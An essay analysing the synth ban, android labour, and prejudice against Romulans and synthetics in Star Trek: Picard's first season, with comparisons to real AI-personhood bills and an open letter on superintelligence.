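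Star Trek has examples of how creating synthetics can harm them. Data meant well when he built Lal, but her fear of being taken from him led to her death. Maddox gave Dahj a false past and sent her as a spy to a planet where, if the harsher reading of the ban is correct, her existence was a crime.

This reasoning supports a ban on manufacturing androids, at least those whose personhood would be in doubt, but it does not support dismantling existing ones. Once an android exists, people already face the dilemma, and destroying a being that may be a person is the wrong that the policy was supposed to prevent. Schwitzgebel's argument also does not require an end to research, since people need to learn more about minds before they can tell which androids would be persons. The law that Jurati describes, which allows theory but forbids manufacture, is fairly close to the policy that the argument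 supports.

One objection to banning synthetics for their own protection is that Dahj might not have wanted it. Before the attack she had a boyfriend and a job she was thrilled about, and it is hard to argue that she would have been better off never existing. Parents also have children in societies that may treat them badly. If the Federation refuses to make synthetics because it would mistreat them, it could decide to stop mistreating them. But until it does, waiting seems wiser than creating more possible victims.

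If the ban had been meant to protect synthetics, lifting it would also have required different grounds. The Federation repeals it after learning that the Mars workers had been hijacked. That discovery rebuts the charge that synthetics are killers but doesn't resolve Schwitzgebel's dilemma. To resolve it, the Federation would have to decide what it owed the next android before anyone built one, and the season ends with no sign that it has.

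Real proposals also differ in what they would forbid. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter with no legal force that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would surpass humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Unlike the synth ban, this prohibition has stated conditions for lifting it, which are broad scientific consensus that development can be done safely and strong public support for it. It would forbid building such systems, and presumably research aimed at building them, but wouldn't require anyone to destroy existing AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would not forbid AI research, the manufacture of AI systems or their existence. A Utah law in place since 2024 stops government bodies from recognizing an AI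 as a legal person, and it likewise doesn't restrict what companies can build. In Schwitzgebel's terms, such measures deny AI systems rights in advance, at the risk of being wrong.

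## Android labour, fear and prejudice

The Federation outlawed every android because of what some androids did on Mars. Whether that was prejudice depends on how much we can infer about the rest of a group from what some of its members did. A fear is based on evidence if it concerns what particular people or machines have done or are likely to do, and if it weakens when the evidence does. Prejudiced people judge a whole group by the acts of some of its members, and often continue to do so after learning that the others weren't involved.

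Reasonable fear is harder to distinguish from prejudice when it concerns machines, because copies of one model run the same software. Anyone who saw one A500 kill its co-workers had good reason to fear the next A500. But a Romulan assassin's actions reveal almost nothing about a Romulan housekeeper, and the A500s' actions are about as poor a guide to an android with a different mind. It would therefore be prejudice to fear Data because of the attack on Mars.

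### Synthetics and Romulans

"Remembrance" pairs the distrust of synthetics with an older distrust of Romulans, and Richter's interview touches on both within minutes. Gavia Baker-Whitelaw's recap for the Daily Dot describes the series as a thriller about refugees and people the state classifies as illegal. It also points to a precedent in *Deep Space Nine*, where Federation law restricts genetically enhanced people such as the station's doctor, Julian Bashir. His parents had him enhanced as a child, so the law restricted him, like Dahj, because of what someone else had done.

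Hostility to Romulans predated the synthetics' attack on Mars. In "Maps and Legends", the second episode, Picard asks Admiral Kirsten Clancy for a ship, and she tells him that fourteen member species had already threatened to leave the Federation over the rescue. In Metawitches' account, Clancy thinks that thousands of other species depended on the Federation staying together, and Picard replies that the Federation doesn't get to decide whether a species lives or dies. After centuries of enmity, the fourteen species had good reason to distrust the Romulan government, but that didn't justify leaving its people to die.

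The premiere then makes Dahj's killers Romulan, which complicates any simple lesson about tolerance. Viewers who have just agreed with Picard that Romulan lives are lives now watch Romulans murder a frightened young woman. Laris and Zhaban, who are also Romulan, are the episode's main safeguard against the conclusion that Romulans in general are dangerous. They look after Picard when he comes home injured, and he never suspects them. The second episode reveals that both once belonged to the Tal Shiar, the feared Romulan secret police, but even that is a poor guide to how they behave now. Laris uses what she learned there to trace Dahj's twin.

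The fourth episode offers a harder case than the two loyal friends in Picard's own house. It is set on Vashti, a planet where Picard once resettled refugees. *Star Trek and human rights* (Conway and Leeder, 2020), an article for the Canadian Museum for Human Rights, describes him tearing down a "Romulans Only" sign and walking into the bar behind it. A former senator accuses him of misleading the Romulans when they most needed help. The sign excludes people because they are not Romulan. The senator, however, is angry about something Picard did, and Picard admits to the crowd that he broke faith with them.

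### What the makers intended

Patrick Stewart's political remarks are mainly about the Federation. Gizmodo Australia quotes him telling Variety that the series was "me responding to the world of Brexit and Trump" and wondering why the Federation and Starfleet hadn't changed. In Spokane Public Radio's *Patrick Stewart Didn't Want To Reprise Captain Picard In A Post-Brexit World* (2020), he says the European Union had made him feel people were heading towards a Federation of their own, and that Britain's departure left him angry and embarrassed. He told Esquire Middle East that the story needed a sense of "national failure" as well as personal failure.

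Director Hanelle Culpepper told CBR that the makers had discussed Romulans as being like Muslims, in that "the actions of a few can drive people to stereotype the whole bunch." She added that they had cut a scene showing how the workers at Picard's vineyard treated Laris and Zhaban because they were Romulan. The scene would have been useful, because without it the premiere shows no ordinary person mistreating a Romulan neighbour, and the prejudice appears only in a journalist's questions and a government's decisions.

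Gizmodo Australia describes this Federation as being in a "moral crisis". Michael Chabon, who ran the first season, answered fans who found it too dark for Star Trek. He wanted to ask what happens when two of the Federation's principles, such as security and liberty, conflict. He answered that at first "it buckles", and may even betray its values. He thought an unshakeable Federation would be a magical land with little to teach anybody. He also wanted to show people living at the Federation's edges, such as refugees and former Starfleet officers.

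None of these remarks is specifically about synthetics, though Culpepper's sentence about stereotyping and Chabon's remark about the conflict between security and liberty both fit them well. Conway and Leeder discuss synthetics directly, grouping them with Romulan refugees and people freed from the Borg as three misunderstood and displaced peoples who need protection. That description suits Dahj and Soji, but it is harder to apply to the androids on Mars, because a worker that feels nothing can't be a victim of prejudice.

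### The workers on Mars

"Maps and Legends" opens on Mars on the day of the 2385 attack. It is a holiday, and most of the human and alien staff are off, but the synthetics are working. They have pale skin and yellow eyes like Data's. A man named Pincus opens their storage area and greets them with "Good morning, plastic people," according to Trek Report's *PICARD*. One of them, F8, joins in his team's banter without quite understanding the jokes. Women at Warp quotes a co-worker as saying, "You can't offend them, they're not people," though Metawitches notes that most of the team tolerate the synthetics and defend F8.

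During the lunch break F8 stops moving, and his eyes change. He starts working the control panels while his colleagues joke that he is lucky not to have to eat the food. The shields fall, and the computer announces that several synthetic units "have been compromised." F8 kills everyone who tries to stop him, uses the defence satellites to attack the planet and shoots himself in the head.

According to a Den of Geek essay on why the Federation seems to want slaves, it is easy to sympathise with the androids, because people keep them in cupboards, insult them and don't pay them. The essay traces the idea of android slavery to a conversation in "The Measure of a Man", during the dispute over whether Data belongs to Starfleet. Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, tells Picard that many worlds have had disposable creatures to do the work nobody else wants. She asks him to picture an army of Datas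 whose welfare nobody has to think about, "whole generations of disposable people." Picard realises that she is talking about slavery, and that "property" has been a comfortable euphemism for it.

Guinan's prediction had already come true for holograms. In the *Voyager* episode "Author, Author", the Doctor writes a novel about being treated as a thing, and his publisher releases a draft without his consent. A tribunal grants him an author's rights but does not recognise him as a person. The episode ends in a Federation mine, where copies of his program dig with pickaxes and quietly pass his book around. These workers can clearly think about their situation.

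The Den of Geek essay also suggests why a society with such advanced machines might keep making this mistake. Nobody in the Federation has to take an unpleasant job for the money. Some of those jobs, such as care work, require a worker who can adapt and get on with people, and a machine that does this well enough may be hard to tell from a person. The argument works better for a nurse than for F8, whose shipyard job didn't obviously require conversation.

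### Whether they are slaves

The lack of pay is weaker evidence of slavery than it seems, because the Federation's human citizens mostly don't work for wages either, since they can have food and housing without them. The important difference is that Pincus could presumably resign, while F8 spent his nights in a cupboard and had no holiday. That would be slavery if F8 had a mind that could want something else.

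There is little evidence that F8, one of the android workers on Mars, was sentient. StarTrek.com's recap calls the workers "clearly non-sentient models made to be workhorses." This fits Jurati's view that her institute, which produced them, was nowhere near making a sentient android. F8 returns a greeting and tries to join in a joke, but a fairly simple program could do both. On screen, he never shows resentment at the insult, asks for anything or does something for its own sake, as Data did when he painted.

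"Clearly" is still too strong, because Data also missed jokes, and even Maddox was once sure that Data wasn't sentient. The co-worker who says F8 isn't a person gives no reason, and nobody on Mars appears to have tested F8. Guinan's point was partly that people who benefit from such workers have little incentive to find out whether they are people. The scene therefore supports a charge of carelessness much better than a charge of slavery. Mark Laherty, reviewing the season for Strange Horizons, mentions the unpaid labour but doesn't think the show is about slavery. That is true of the later episodes, which almost never return to the workers' lives.

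In a comment under her own review, Nussbaum says the season's biggest missed opportunity was to explore whether people may enslave intelligent beings because they made them for a particular task. She thinks it focused instead on whether synthetics are good or evil. The question of enslavement would matter even if every synthetic were harmless, because a law that made androids safe would not help an android who wanted to leave.

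The rest of the season shows that F8 didn't decide to attack, which rules out some viewers' interpretation of the attack as an uprising. Castro and Sethness Castro, in *Bibliophilia & Anarchism in Star Trek*, describe the androids as rebelling against their effective enslavement. If F8 had feelings after all, he was another victim, since somebody made him kill his colleagues and then himself.

A reader's comment on Nussbaum's review compares such hijacked androids with people whom the Borg have absorbed. The best example is Picard, whom the Borg used to lead an attack that killed thousands of Starfleet personnel. Starfleet treated him as a victim and gave him back his ship. It knew what the Borg had done to him, but if any record of the computer's alert survived, it also had a strong hint that somebody had tampered with the androids.

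### The Zhat Vash and the warning

The Zhat Vash, a secret Romulan order, was behind the attack on Mars. Commodore Oh, a member the order had placed in Starfleet as head of security, arranged the attack to turn the Federation against synthetics. Most of the Tal Shiar consider the order a myth, but Laris tells Picard about it in the second episode. Its members loathe artificial life and guard a secret that can supposedly break a person's mind. Laris points out that Romulans have no androids and limit their computers to numerical work.

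Their secret is a message hundreds of thousands of years old. The Romulans took it as a warning from a dead civilisation about where artificial life leads, and many who saw it went mad. According to DeCandido, in *I noticed a little turbulence* (2020), the message has this effect because its makers meant it for synthetic minds. The makers are an alliance of synthetic beings who watch over others of their kind and will come if called. Nussbaum summarises their message as a claim that peace with organic life is impossible and an offer to wipe it out.

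The Zhat Vash therefore have some evidence for their fear, and they are right that the machines exist and could end all organic life. But this is evidence about the senders of the message, and the Zhat Vash treat it as proof against every android. Dahj had never heard of the message when they killed her. Some nine years earlier, Oh had ordered a Starfleet captain to kill two peaceful envoys from Coppelius, and the captain later took his own life. The attack on Mars also destroyed the fleet that was supposed to save the Romulans themselves.

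Jurati's story illustrates how this fear works. Oh shows her the vision by telepathy, and Jurati is so horrified that she kills Maddox, her former lover, for having made synthetics. Then she meets Soji and decides not to harm her. The vision is as frightening as before, but Jurati now also has evidence about this particular android.

Commodore Oh makes Culpepper's comparison with Muslims rather awkward. Prejudiced people often imagine that members of a minority have secretly infiltrated the government, and in this story a Romulan conspiracy really has. Laris, Zhaban and the refugees on Vashti show that most Romulans have nothing to do with it, but the plot still confirms the kind of paranoid suspicion that the series was meant to discourage.

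### Whether the infiltrators excuse the Federation

Nussbaum objects that Oh's guilt shifts the blame from the Federation to an "Outside Agitator". She thinks the season abandoned a good subject, how terrorism can destabilise a liberal society, in favour of a villain. Another reader of her review argues more generally that false-flag plots replace questions about institutions with masterminds and dramatic reveals.

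The events of the story don't excuse the Federation. Oh could arrange an attack and give bad advice, but she couldn't make the Federation ban every android or keep the ban for fourteen years. The fourteen species had made their threat over the Romulans before the attack on Mars. In a flashback in the third episode, quoted in Silliman's *Inner pain leads to the best quotes from Star Trek*, Picard comes out of a meeting after the attack and complains of his own side that "nobody is thinking, nobody is listening." This fits Chabon's plan, which needed an outside force to test the Federation and the Federation to fail.

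Nussbaum is right, though, about how the season treats that failure. It shows the conspiracy in detail, but nobody in the Federation has to answer for the ban. In the finale, Riker arrives with a Starfleet armada and announces that the synthetics are under Federation protection, and the Federation lifts the ban soon afterwards. Any debate behind these decisions happens off screen, so viewers never learn whether the Federation changed its mind about synthetics or only found someone else to blame for the attack on Mars.

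### Whether the androids prove their enemies right

Nussbaum also objects that the androids on Coppelius prove the bigots right when they decide to summon the machines. DeCandido was also disappointed that "the synths are evil", but he wanted to see the second half before making up his mind.

The most natural reply is that persecution produced the threat. In Castro and Sethness Castro's interpretation of the episode, a group facing extermination responds by threatening everyone else with the same. In CBS's article on The Ready Room, Isa Briones gives a similar account of her character Sutra, whose sister Jana was one of the two murdered envoys. The androids on Coppelius have little experience of the world, and Jana's death leaves Sutra unable to trust any organic being.

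The plot supports this reply better than its defenders notice. Sutra learns what the message means by reading Jurati's mind, and Jurati has the vision only because Oh gave it to her. The Zhat Vash had spent centuries trying to keep synthetics from contacting the machines, yet they passed on the invitation to do so. They also killed Jana and sent a fleet of 218 ships, which gave the androids a motive and a deadline. If the order had not tried to prevent the disaster, the androids would probably have had neither the means nor a reason to cause it.

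Soji's change of heart also suggests that she acted from fear of extermination. She opens the way for the machines, then closes it once Riker's fleet is there to protect her people. Nussbaum dislikes this because a show of force seems to persuade Soji when Picard's sacrifice should have. That is a fair criticism of the drama, but an android who simply hated organic life would have had no reason to stop when the danger passed.

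Persecution doesn't explain everything the androids do, however. Sutra frees the captured Romulan spy Narek and lets him kill another android, Saga, so that she can use the death to win the others over. The approaching fleet didn't force her to betray her own people. Altan Soong switches her off when he discovers what she did, so nobody finds out whether Riker's arrival would have satisfied her too. The other androids agreed to the deaths of countless people who had never heard of them. They condemned all organic beings for what some had done, which is the same error the Zhat Vash make.

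The repeal does not remove the danger either. Nussbaum notes that any synthetic could still find the message and call the machines, and that one community has already shown it was willing to. The fear is reasonable, but the season ignores it. The sensible response would be to guard the message and any equipment needed to answer it, and to give synthetics no reason to want rescue. Outlawing them again would also outlaw Picard, who dies of a brain disease in the finale and wakes up in a synthetic body.
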